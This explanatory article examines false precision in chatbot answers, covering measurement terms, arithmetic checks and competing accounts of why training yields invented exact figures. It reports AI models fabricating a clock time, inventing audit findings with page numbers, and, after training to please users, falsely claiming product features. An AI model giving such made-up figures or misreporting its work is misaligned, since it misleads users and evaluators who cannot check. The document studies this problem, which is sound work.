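# False precision and invented figures as credibility signals in AI answers

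## What false precision is and how to recognise it

False precision means stating a number more exactly than the speaker's knowledge supports. Statisticians and engineers have long warned against it. In an old joke, a museum guide tells visitors that a dinosaur skeleton is 100,000,005 years old, because it was 100 million years old when he started the job five years ago. AI chatbots make the same mistake. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces an exchange from October 2024 in which a user asked a commercial chatbot for the time in Tokyo. The chatbot had no clock, but it answered that it was 3:47 PM. When the user objected that it had no live information, it apologised and admitted that it could not know the time.

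Chatbots run on language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce a likely continuation, and a question about the time is likely to be followed by a time. The 47 makes the answer convincing. The user would have recognised "probably the afternoon" as a guess, but a time given to the minute suggests that somebody has looked at a clock. People take an exact number as a sign that whoever gave it is confident or well informed, an inference called the precision cue. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* illustrates it by comparing 3012 with 3000. Researchers disagree about how much such numbers lead people to believe chatbots, and about whether training encourages chatbots to produce them.

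### Accuracy, precision and granularity

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology publishes the standard dictionary of measurement terms. In it JCGM (2012) defines accuracy as how closely a measured value agrees with the true value, and precision as how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree with one another. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy every single morning is precise and inaccurate. (People mix the two words up often enough that the dictionary has a note about it.)

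Granularity is how fine a unit a number is given in, so 1,847 is more granular than "about 1,800". Unlike accuracy and precision, which depend on how someone found the number, granularity depends only on how they wrote it down, so a person or a program can add as much of it as they like without measuring anything.

A number is falsely precise when its granularity is finer than its uncertainty allows. JCGM define uncertainty as the spread of the values that one attributes to a quantity, given the information used. *Good Laboratory Practice for Rounding Expanded Uncertainties and Calibration Values* (2019), from the US standards institute NIST, tells laboratories to round the uncertainty to two significant digits and then round the result to the same decimal place. If a calculation gives 1.3578 mg with an uncertainty of 0.5775 mg, the laboratory reports 1.36 mg ± 0.58 mg. A long number is not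 necessarily falsely precise, and the same rule lets a laboratory report the volume of a flask as 2,000.714 mL when the uncertainty is only 0.084 mL. Long numbers in the working are not a fault either, since NIST want rounding to wait until the last step.

A falsely precise number also differs from a number that is exact and wrong. Someone in Tokyo who reads 2:47 off a clock that runs an hour slow is wrong, but has grounds for naming a minute. The chatbot had no such grounds, so its answer would have been baseless even if the time in Tokyo had happened to be 3:47. A better clock would fix the person's error, but the chatbot needs to make a less precise claim.

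*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a broader version of the fault, called overcommitment, in which the evidence does not support a claim at the level of detail the model gives. In the paper's example, the evidence shows that the parties signed an agreement in Geneva but does not establish the year the model supplies. This suggests testing a claim by making it less specific and checking it against the evidence again. If the evidence supports the less specific version, the problem was excess detail; if not, even the less specific claim is unsupported.

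One team ran something close to this test at scale. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, drafted answers to 2,280 factual prompts, and the team's software split the drafts into 11,705 claims. The evidence supported 92.3% of them as written, and about 900 failed. The team's totals imply that the evidence would have supported a coarser wording of about 250 of the 900, while about 650 had no support at either level. This split is rough because the claims cover names and relations as well as numbers, and the software proposed only one coarser wording for each. Still, overstated detail seems to be a real part of the problem, though probably a smaller part than claims with no support at all.

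Rounding fixes false precision when there is some knowledge to round to. It doesn't fix spurious quantification, which means putting numbers or calculations on something that nobody has measured or estimated. The Tokyo answer is an example of this too. The program had no clock and no other clue to the hour, so "about a quarter to four" would have been as baseless as 3:47.

### Three forms

The simplest form of false precision is the over-exact fact. In an invented example, a user asks how many dockers joined a strike in 1911, the surviving accounts say "nearly two thousand", and a chatbot answers 1,847. The number is plausible and fits the accounts, but the last three digits are made up. People who want to produce convincing falsehoods use this form on purpose. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) tests whether models can withstand bad arguments, and its instructions for generating false facts call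 for made-up statistics, such as a "17.3% increase", to give the material a "veneer of credibility". This shows that the designers expected such figures to persuade, but it isn't evidence that they do.

A model can also invent a confidence figure. It might write, for example, "I am 92% confident that this clause in your lease is unenforceable." The probability a model gives for its own answer is its stated confidence, which research papers call "verbalized confidence". Such a figure can be trustworthy, as a weather forecaster's 70% chance of rain usually is, but only if it is calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. About 92% of the answers given with 92% confidence should turn out to be correct. A single answer about a lease is not enough to check this.

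Psychologists have a related term, overprecision, which *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) defines as unwarranted certainty in the accuracy of one's beliefs. Overprecision is about how sure someone is, while false precision is about how they write the number, so one can occur without the other. For example, a cautious analyst may paste five decimals from a spreadsheet without believing any of them. Bahaj and colleagues found that asking two now-old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, for more confidence did not produce wider ranges.

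The calculation from made-up inputs is harder to spot, because the arithmetic is usually correct. One variety is the weighted score table. Suppose a user asks which of two cities to move to, and a chatbot produces this (invented) comparison:

| | Weight | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of living | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Jobs | 0.40 | 9 | 7 |
| Climate | 0.25 | 8 | 8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.70** | **7.60** |

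City A wins by a tenth of a point, but nobody measured the scores or asked the user about the weights. Moving 0.05 of weight from jobs to cost of living, a reasonable change, makes City B win by 7.65 to 7.55. The table therefore can't settle which city comes first, even though it gives figures to two decimal places.

The other variety is the chain of guesses. Suppose, in another invented example, that someone asks a chatbot how many office chairs a country's firms throw away each year. The chatbot assumes 52,000 offices, 14 chairs in each, 31% of chairs replaced every year, 22% of those thrown away rather than resold, and a factor of 1.6 to allow for offices missing from the register. It multiplies the five figures and reports 79,439 chairs. Anyone who repeats the multiplication will get the same result, which may well make the answer more convincing.

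### Two checks that need only arithmetic

Some falsely precise numbers give themselves away, and a reader with a calculator can catch them without looking anything up.

The first check is for surveys. Say that a survey of 2,400 people finds 75% in favour of something. Pollsters usually report a 95% interval with such a result, a range from a procedure that captures the true share in 95 samples out of 100. For a simple random sample the interval is

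75% ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400).

The fraction under the root comes to about 0.000078, and its square root is about 0.0088. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0173, or 1.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 73.3% to 76.7%. If the report gives it as 74.97% to 75.03%, that is about 58 times too narrow. Because the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about 58², or some 3,300, times as many respondents, which is about 8 million people.

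The impossible interval comes from *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), where a fictional analyst reports it from data on 2,400 customer accounts. Pradhan and Goley found that it swayed language models weighing several sources nearly as much as a valid one did. Their valid interval was 72% to 78%, a little wider than the formula gives. The extra width isn't suspicious, because the formula covers only chance variation in who gets sampled, and real studies have other sources of error, such as people who do not reply. An interval is suspicious when it is much narrower than the formula allows.

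The same formula shows how little a single confidence figure can mean. Telling a model that is right 92% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time requires a margin of error of about two points. That takes roughly 860 checked answers, and few users will ever have that many for lease questions.

For a chain of guesses the check works on the uncertainty of the inputs. Suppose that each of the five guesses about office chairs is uncertain by a factor of 2, so that the truth could easily be half the guess or double it. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and on the logarithmic scale each guess is off by about ln 2, or 0.69, in one direction or the other. If the guesses are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel: the total grows with the square root of the number of guesses. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about

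e^(√5 × ln 2) = e^1.55 ≈ 4.7.

The estimate of 79,439 chairs could easily be 17,000 or 370,000 instead, and it makes no sense to print five digits when even the first is in doubt. That range, a factor of 4.7 each way, may understate the uncertainty. If the factor of 2 on each guess stands for one standard deviation, the range will contain the truth only about two times in three, and a 95% range needs a factor of about 21 each way. If the guesses share a bias, for example because they all rely on one optimistic trade report, the errors do not cancel, and in the worst case the factor is 2⁵, or 32.

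Rough estimates are legitimate when they are recognisably rough. Physics teachers set such chains of estimates as exercises, called Fermi problems after Enrico Fermi, who estimated the yield of the first atomic bomb test at ten kilotons by watching how far the blast carried some scraps of paper. The accepted value is a little over twenty. His error of about a factor of two was acceptable because ten kilotons was plainly a round number. A chatbot that answered "somewhere in the tens or hundreds of thousands of chairs" would be giving the same kind of estimate.

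### Why readers seldom check

Readers can't check most overly precise facts by calculation. To verify a figure like "1,847 dockers", they have to find a source, which takes far longer than it took the chatbot to write the number.

Wrong AI answers usually sound as confident as correct ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that two raters scored 5,620 model responses and found no hedge of any kind in 75.3% of the wrong ones. Hedging predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A reader who trusts the plain statements and doubts the hedged ones will therefore do only slightly better than chance.

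Looking the number up can fail too, most often on obscure topics. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from what they had learned in training. The auditors could confirm 94% of the claims on central topics but only 56% on the most obscure ones. They could refute less than 2% at every level of obscurity, so more than 40% of the claims on the most obscure topics were neither confirmed nor refuted. *LLMPEDIA* takes this to mean that the models know things outside sources don't cover. That may be so, but a claim no one can check may also be a guess, and the reader can't tell which it is.

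Sometimes a false number looks like an aid to checking. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a model asked to find nonsense that researchers had planted in documents. When given large batches, it returned tidy tables of findings, each with a page number, that appeared nowhere in the documents. One was a "flying pancake". A reader could have checked any finding by turning to the page, but an audit is no use if the reader has to check every finding. A page number also tends to reassure people because it seems to make checking unnecessary.

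### Feedback training and those who judge the answers

The people who judge a chatbot's answers during training face the same difficulty as other readers. After a language model has learned to continue text, developers use feedback training to make it produce answers that score well with some evaluator. In the classic method, as DeVilling describes it, developers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then collect preference data, which are records of which of two answers people chose, and fit a second model to those choices. Finally, the chatbot writes many answers, the second model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure does not require anyone to confirm that a number is correct. DeVilling also argues that people mark down admissions of ignorance, so training encourages confident guessing,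 but the paper is a philosophical argument with illustrative examples and no measurements of its own.

Raters read a question with two answers and pick the better one, often on several grounds at once, such as helpfulness, clarity and correctness. A reward model learns from this preference data to score answers itself, because no company could pay people to read every answer that training produces. In the usual set-up, if answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the reward model's predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Suppose, hypothetically, that raters chose the answer with the more exact number in 55 of every 100 otherwise equal pairs. The reward model would learn to give exactness a bonus of about 0.2 points, and the chatbot could raise its score on any question by giving a more exact number, whether or not it knew the right one. An AI judge is a language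 model that a developer prompts to grade or compare answers. It needs no preference data of its own, and developers use AI judges both to run benchmarks and to replace raters in training, although DeVilling warns that AI feedback inherits human preferences unless somebody retrains it. Any of these evaluators may accept a wrong answer as right, and the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts is its false positive rate.

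A developer who knows the correct answers can also score stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is right. The best-known example, the Brier score, sets a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers some kind of question correctly 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.21 when its stated confidence is 70%, and about 0.26 when its stated confidence is 92% because that sounds better.

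## Three views of why models give exact figures and whether they should

Developers would have little trouble with false precision if they could check every figure against the truth, but chatbots produce far too many figures for that. Researchers disagree about what training teaches models instead. The approval view holds that raters approve of exact figures more than they should, and that feedback training then makes giving such figures a habit. According to the by-product view, raters care little about numbers as such, and models give exact figures because they imitate text full of them and because training favours direct answers and guesses. The information view defends exact figures on the grounds that an exact estimate tells a reader more than a vague one, and locates the fault in the confidence with which models present it.

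Someone could accept much of all three views, but each leads to a different fix. If models give exact figures because raters approve of them, raters should mark down unsupported figures. If the figures are a by-product of rewarding guesses, developers should stop rewarding guesses. If the figures are useful information, developers should keep them and work on making the models' stated confidence accurate.

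### The approval view

Listeners usually take a round number as approximate and other numbers as exact. In an example from *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, a speaker can usually call 52 "50" without misleading anyone, but calling 50 "52" may mislead. Speakers also round when they don't know the exact value, so a listener who hears 52 has some reason to think the speaker has counted. This cue works tolerably well among honest people because they normally have to look something up before giving an exact figure, whereas a chatbot can produce one without doing so.

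A rater might compare two answers about the 1911 dock strike, one with "1,847 dockers" and the other with "a large number of dockers". Checking the figure would mean searching old newspapers, so the rater takes its precision as a sign of accuracy and prefers that answer. The reward model, which has no access to the newspapers either, learns the same preference. Without anyone deciding to reward invention, the chatbot then learns to add exact figures, since that is about the easiest way to raise its score.

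DeVilling makes a version of this argument about confident answers in general. One example is a chatbot that tells a customer to expect a parcel within three to five business days, although it has no access to shipping records. DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's notion of bullshit, speech produced without regard to whether it is true, and applies it to the training reward rather than the speaker's motives. If the truth of an answer doesn't affect its score, training will produce bullshit without anyone intending it.

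How much checking would break the chain? Take some invented rates. Raters accept a wrong answer 40% of the time if it is vague, and 55% of the time if it contains an exact figure that they haven't checked. They reject any figure that they check and find false. If they check a share c of the figures, exactness pays as long as

(1 − c) × 0.55 > 0.40,

which means as long as c is below 1 − 0.40/0.55, or about 27%. Raters who look up one figure in ten still accept 49.5% of the false ones, well above the 40% for vague answers. The threshold depends heavily on how much an exact figure impresses people. If an unchecked figure wins acceptance only 45% of the time, checking a little over one in nine is enough. Lucky guesses push the other way: if one exact guess in ten is right, and raters always accept a figure they have confirmed, the threshold rises from 27% to a third.

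An average can also hide topics where raters rarely check the figures. If raters check half the figures on famous events and 5% of those on obscure ones, false figures get through 27.5% of the time on the famous events and about 52% on the obscure ones. Training would then encourage made-up figures about obscure events, which readers could not catch, while discouraging those about famous events, which readers could have caught anyway.

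Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, reach a gloomier result about a related temptation. In their mathematical model, a company has advertised how reliable its AI is and wants it to look equally reliable to a user with, say, a tax question. A reliable source leans on its own evidence, so its estimates tend to stray further from what the user already believed. A weaker one can pass for reliable by exaggerating, which here means moving its answers further from the user's expectation than its evidence warrants. If users check every answer with the same probability, more checking shrinks the exaggeration that suits the company best but never removes it, even when they check everything. This is because the penalty from a check grows with the square of the exaggeration. Halving the exaggeration cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough exaggeration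 always pays. (The strike illustration has a threshold only because its raters reject any false figure outright.)

The result changes when users check surprising answers much more often than unsurprising ones. Some of the company's best answers are then closer to the user's beliefs than the evidence warrants. This is only an analogy for false precision, because Cheng and Reshidi study how far an estimate strays, not how many digits it has. But it fits the invented 1,847, which nobody has a reason to look up because it is consistent with "nearly two thousand".

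Supporters of the approval view can also point to an experiment in which training to please users made unsupported claims far more common. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had small models, now old, act as shopping assistants and answer questions about the cheapest of three products. When the product record didn't mention the feature a customer wanted, one model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% afterwards. When the record showed that the product lacked the feature, the model's false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. Its internal probabilities suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the products, but its claims depended less on the information it had.

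On this view, chatbots should give far fewer exact figures. DeVilling wants raters to mark down unjustified assertions and training to reward "I don't know" when confidence is low. DeVilling also proposes a ratio of how confidently an answer makes a claim to how much evidence supports it, with values far above 1 indicating overreach, but concedes that measuring the evidence is an unsolved engineering problem. The principle is still easy to apply to the strike, where a chatbot whose sources give "nearly two thousand" should use the same wording.

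### The by-product view

When someone asks how many dockers joined a strike, a direct reply has to contain a number. A rater who prefers "1,847" to "a large number" may want a direct answer and not care about the last three digits. The invented rates of 55% and 40% can't distinguish this motive from a preference for precision, because the exact answer is also the direct one. A fair test would compare "1,847" with "about 1,800", since both answer the question directly.

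If raters don't care about exact figures, the figures probably come from the text that models learn from. Encyclopedias, news reports and company accounts are full of them. These sources are also a skewed sample of what people know, because a historian who can't find the number of strikers usually leaves the sentence out. The training text will include thousands of sentences in which a four-digit number follows "the number of strikers was", but perhaps one or none about the strike the model is asked about. The model can learn the form of the answer without learning the answer, so we would expect it to give well-formed wrong numbers even before raters are involved.

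Later training can make this worse even if it doesn't reward numbers as such. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance, so a guess can only help the score. If the question asks for a year, the model has to name one to have a chance at the point.

People do something similar without being trained to please a rater. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants choose how precise an answer to give. Someone who knows a fair amount can usually find a level of detail that is both safe and useful, but someone who knows little has to choose between a safe answer that is too broad to be useful and a useful one that is too risky. Participants in that position often gave a more precise answer than their confidence supported, although they could have given a coarser one.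 When they had a "don't know" option, they could avoid the choice. The comparison with chatbots is loose, but the study shows that a demand for an informative answer can by itself produce over-exact answers.

Holders of the by-product view can also cite the shopping experiment as support. The models there made claims about product features, such as whether a phone supports 5G, which can be stated without figures. Training that rewards assertion in general would produce the same rise in false claims, and would also produce false figures whenever a user asks for a figure. Raters may also dislike needless digits. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* cites research in which people found unnecessary precision pedantic or socially inappropriate. If raters react that way, unnecessary precision lowers their approval, whereas the approval view holds that it raises it.

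On this account, telling chatbots to round their figures wouldn't stop them from guessing. Developers should instead give credit for "I don't know" and for true answers that are less specific than requested. Chatbots should then guess less often and so invent fewer exact figures.

The by-product view is most convincing for facts stated too exactly. It has more trouble explaining why a chatbot would volunteer a sentence like "I am 92% confident that this clause is unenforceable", since people seldom put percentages on their own claims and a model has few examples to imitate. When a user asks for a percentage, the number is a direct reply.

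### The information view

Both arguments so far treat the exact figure as a fault. Gregory Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, thinks people are often too quick to round. Suppose someone's offhand best guess is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan this year. Saying "12%" may sound immodest, so they say "10%" or "pretty unlikely". Lewis objects that this discards information and still doesn't show how unsure they are. "Roughly 1,000" could mean that the speaker is unsure of the last three digits, the first digit, or how many digits there are.

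The discarded information can matter later. Anyone who uses the famine estimate in a larger calculation, such as the value of a relief programme, carries forward an error of one sixth. Lewis also says that rounding percentages to the nearest ten percentage points loses half the information, which is correct in the technical sense because choosing among a hundred values takes about 6.6 bits and choosing among ten takes 3.3. But readers of the essay pointed out, and Lewis agreed, that the remaining half is more valuable, since most people would rather know that a risk is in the tens of per cent than know its last digit.

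Lewis's solution is to give the exact estimate and then say separately how firm it is, which he calls its resilience. The speaker might say "12%, but if I spent another five hours on this I'd expect to move by six points". Two estimates can be the same but differ in resilience. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and someone with no clue would also give a 50% chance that it is now before noon in a town they have never heard of. Further study will hardly change the first estimate, but a few seconds online will move the second close to 0 or 100%. Readers can't see this difference if they are given only "50%", and changing it to "roughly 50%" does little to help.

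He does not want decimals everywhere. If one in seven patients recovers on a new treatment, he says, a doctor shouldn't report 14.285% without elaboration. And someone making a quick trip into town should just say they'll be back in a quarter of an hour or so.

### What rounding costs

The squared penalty of the Brier score puts a price on rounding a probability. If an event has a true probability p and someone reports q, the average penalty is

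p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) term comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The (q − p)² term is the added penalty for reporting the wrong number. Rounding 12% to 10% adds 0.02², or 0.0004, which is less than half a per cent of the unavoidable penalty of 0.1056. If the speaker says "unlikely" and the listener takes that to mean 25%, the added penalty is 0.13², or 0.0169, which is 16% of the unavoidable one. By this arithmetic, the information view has a good case against vague words but a rather weak one against round numbers.

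Vague words have done damage. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from 1961, when the US Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the phrase meant the odds were favourable.

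Friedman and colleagues also measured how much rounding reduces forecasters' accuracy. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved each forecast to the middle of its bin, and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. Seven bins correspond roughly to phrases like "unlikely" and "very likely", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and two to verbs such as "we assess". The superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year.

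| Average rise in Brier score | 7 bins | 3 bins | 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

A few questions with very large losses inflate the superforecasters' averages, but even their median loss with seven bins was 10.2%. Rounding hurts them most because they often give probabilities near 0 or 100%, and are often right to. The lowest of seven bins runs from 0 to about 14%, so rounding turns a 1% forecast into one of about 7%. If 1% was correct, the average penalty rises by more than a third.

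Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, objected to numerical probabilities because they suggest "a degree of precision that does not exist", and asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 one. Friedman and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster can reliably use about 11 bins, each about nine points wide, so steps of one in ten do mean something for the best forecasters. By this measure, there is little evidence that even superforecasters gain from using single percentage points. Lewis replies that a loss too small to detect is still a loss, and that an unrounded estimate should be slightly better on average if it contains any signal at all. He is probably right, but the benefit depends on how much signal there is. The untrained forecasters lost only half a per cent with seven bins because their numbers contained less information. The second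 digit in a chatbot's "92%" is justified only if the chatbot is good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Accuracy against informativeness

Forecasts are a special case because a probability already expresses uncertainty. For other quantities, the information view can draw on a psychology paper, *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), which proposed that people judge an estimate on two competing qualities, accuracy and informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the truth but is less informative.

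Yaniv and Foster (1997) argue in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that people will accept some error to get a more informative answer. In one of their studies, participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". Participants were told that the correct answer was 159, yet 90% of them preferred 140–150, which excludes it. The preference is defensible, because anyone who needed a single number would have done slightly better with the middle of the narrow range, which is 14 away from the correct answer, than with the middle of the wide one, which is 16 away.

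This conflicts with the checking illustration's assumption that raters reject every figure they find to be false. If raters behave like these participants, who had the right answer in front of them, they may accept a near miss even after checking it, and they would have to check more than 27% of figures to remove the advantage of giving exact ones. Yaniv and Foster add that listeners can judge how informative an estimate is as soon as they hear it, but find out whether it was accurate only later, if at all. This gives a speaker who wants immediate approval a reason to be specific.

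Yaniv and Foster found that people's ranges were much too narrow but still reflected how far off their answers were likely to be. They gave students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, and asked one group for ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. Only 43% of the ranges did. To reach 95%, the typical student would have had to make every range 17 times as wide. Someone who put the population of the United States at 200 to 260 million would have needed a range from below zero to 740 million. Yet the widths of the ranges did predict the errors, with an average correlation of 0.76 on a logarithmic scale. A student was usually closer to the truth when giving a narrow range than when giving a wide one.

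So exactness can be informative even when speakers are overconfident, if they are more exact about some things than others. An essay written with the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern defends narrow guesses in similar terms. Someone who names one candidate as the likely winner of a party's nomination is more likely to be wrong than someone who names two, but gives more information, which may be a reasonable trade. On this view, a chatbot that writes four digits on every subject is a problem because its exactness no longer depends on what it has learned, and rounding every answer to two digits would not fix this.

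Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, apply the same reasoning to factual answers from AI. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for a confident error and call a wrong answer with a proper warning a hypothesis, because a model that avoids errors by refusing to answer when unsure also withholds many correct answers. In a simulation, a model with well-calibrated confidence starts with 25% of its answers wrong and separates right answers from wrong ones only moderately well. To bring its errors down to 5% by refusing, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give the specific answer and say how sure it is, with a warning that reflects whether it would give the same answer if asked again.

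### Whether readers take in the caveat

All of this depends on the reader taking in both the figure and the caveat, and a commenter on Lewis's essay doubted that most people would. The commenter wrote that if you told a man in the pub there was a 12.4% chance of famine in Sudan, he would take you for an expert because you were so exact. He might even trust you over someone who knows about Sudan but says "10%". Another commenter asked whether the caveat solves this, because listeners may fix on the number and overrate the speaker's certainty even when they hear the rest. Caveats also tend to get lost when a journalist quotes the 12% or someone enters it in a spreadsheet.

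Lewis replied that listeners will fix on whatever number they get, so it may as well be the most accurate one. He conceded that some listeners will take "12%" to be accurate to the nearest per cent whatever caveat follows, and that for them "roughly 10%" may convey the speaker's belief better. He still thinks an exact figure with a caveat is worth the trouble when the stakes are high. This is sensible for a person who can judge the audience, but a chatbot often has little idea who is reading, and a reader who skips the caveat will see only the exact figure.

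Some evidence suggests that numbers make readers more careful. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments in which national security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when participants estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the poorer estimators. A chatbot that writes its own percentages is also estimating, so if it resembles those participants, asking it for a number could make it more overconfident.

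One way to avoid false precision is to train models to give less exact answers when they are unsure, as Ellinger and Groh (2026) did with four models in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*. They note that answering "probably March 10, 1879" when asked for Einstein's date of birth doesn't show whether the day, the month or the year is in doubt. For questions about dates and places, they sampled 20 answers from a model and looked for the finest detail that at least 16 shared. If the answers agreed on 1879 but not on the day and month, the model learned to answer "1879", and if they agreed on nothing, it learned to answer that it didn't know. The method relies on agreement, which doesn't guarantee truth, since a model that has learned the wrong year may repeat it 20 times.

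Their scoring gives −1 for a wrong answer, 0 for no answer, and more for a right answer the further it narrows things down, with 1 for an exact day and about 0.54 for a year. A model that is certain of the year can score about 0.54 by giving only the year. Naming the day has an expected score of 2P − 1, where P is the chance that the day is right, so it is the better choice only if P is above about 77%. With a milder penalty for errors, the model should risk an exact answer more often, so how exact an answer should be depends partly on how much harm a wrong one does.

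Coarser answers also have drawbacks. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) reports a clear trade-off between accuracy and specificity on two sets of factual questions. A model that gives up enough detail to be accurate can end up with answers that are true but useless. Huang and colleagues, who favour coarser claims where the evidence is limited, warn that a developer could misuse the technique to make a weak system look trustworthy just by making its answers vague. They want developers to report how much detail the answers keep as well as how much of it the evidence supports.

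### Where the views part

The approval view holds only if exactness makes figures more believable when readers can't check them. The information view depends on readers adjusting their trust in response to caveats, which is a harder condition to meet. If readers ignore caveats, coarser answers are safer even from a model that reports its confidence honestly.

The by-product view and the approval view both predict that raters will prefer "1,847" to "a large number". The by-product view predicts that raters will be indifferent between "1,847" and "about 1,800", while the approval view predicts that they will still prefer "1,847". Comparisons in which the two answers also differ in length, directness or correctness can't show which prediction is right.

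Reward models and AI judges may have learned, from people or from text, to treat exact figures as a sign of credibility, and they may apply this cue more consistently than any person would. A chatbot could then learn to add digits even if human raters hardly notice them.

The information view depends more than the others on whether a model's stated confidence is informative. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A model that writes "60%" beside every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Yona and colleagues point out, but the figure doesn't help the reader decide which answers to doubt. If answers marked 92% are right no more often than answers marked 70%, printing the figure preserves no information and may mislead.

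The approval and by-product views also differ on which stage of training is responsible. Supporters of the approval view blame feedback training, while supporters of the by-product view think the habit begins earlier, when a model learns to continue text. Comparing the same model before and after feedback training would help settle this. If the model already writes "1,847 dockers" before feedback training, imitation is enough to explain the figure. If such figures become more common afterwards, even among equally direct answers, feedback training has also contributed.

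## When people believe an exact number and when they stop

The approval view depends on people finding "1,847 dockers" more believable than "about 1,800 dockers", even though both answer the question. The psychologists Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer tested a similar comparison in experiments published in 2014, years before chatbots were in common use. They showed 187 undergraduates the answers to ten questions, some exact ("2,611 miles") and others round ("2,600 miles"), and asked how confident the person behind each answer had been. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, the students judged people who gave more digits to be more confident.

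Listeners can think a speaker is confident without believing them, so the team also ran a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which 163 paid players guessed what things cost. Audience members suggested prices, some round ($60) and some exact ($63), and the players chose which of them would advise them in later rounds. They preferred the people who had named exact prices. Neither InvestmentNews nor the Association for Psychological Science gives the size of this preference in its account of the experiments. But $60 and $63 are equally direct answers, so the by-product view can't explain the preference as a taste for directness. That supports the approval view's main premise, at least when people are listening to other people.

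People tend to believe the more confident speaker, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is sensible as long as the people who know more also sound more confident. In conversation, listeners can judge confidence from eye contact, posture and nervous gestures, and most earlier research concentrated on those. Most chatbot answers are written, and in writing an exact number is one of the few signs of confidence left. Oppenheimer warned speakers who might exploit this that a specific figure is more likely to be wrong and that being confident and wrong may lose them trust later, though this only deters speakers whose listeners discover the error.

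### Why listeners hear evidence in digits

Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, trace the precision cue to the rules of ordinary conversation. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people understand each other because each assumes the other is cooperating. A cooperative speaker says only what they have grounds for, and gives only as much detail as the listener needs. Listeners therefore assume that someone who gives an exact figure has evidence for it. If a friend says "I'll be there in 2 hours" and arrives half an hour late, they haven't misled anyone, but if they said "in 115 minutes" and were that late, the people waiting would start to worry.

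Zhang and Schwarz tested how people interpret the same length of time in different units. They asked 267 people on a university campus to imagine that a dealer had promised to repair their car in "1 month", "30 days" or "31 days", and to name the shortest and longest wait they thought possible. The gap between the shortest and longest waits averaged 24.8 days for "1 month", 20.6 for "30 days" and 20.3 for "31 days". In a similar experiment, 90 students marked on a calendar when a building project might finish. Their dates spanned 140 days if the announcement said "1 year", 105 if it said "12 months" and 84 if it said "52 weeks".

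The units also changed what people chose. Another 84 participants imagined renting a GPS device for a difficult hike of an hour and a half. The cheaper device had a battery life of "up to 2 hours" or "up to 120 minutes", and the more expensive one lasted an hour longer. When battery life was given in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, compared with 26% when it was given in hours. People were apparently more willing to rely on the estimate when it was expressed in minutes.

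One detail of the car experiment makes it harder to carry the result over to digits. "31 days" is a less round number than "30 days", yet people treated the two alike. The unit moved them and the odd last digit did not. (It isn't a perfect test, since plenty of months have 31 days.)

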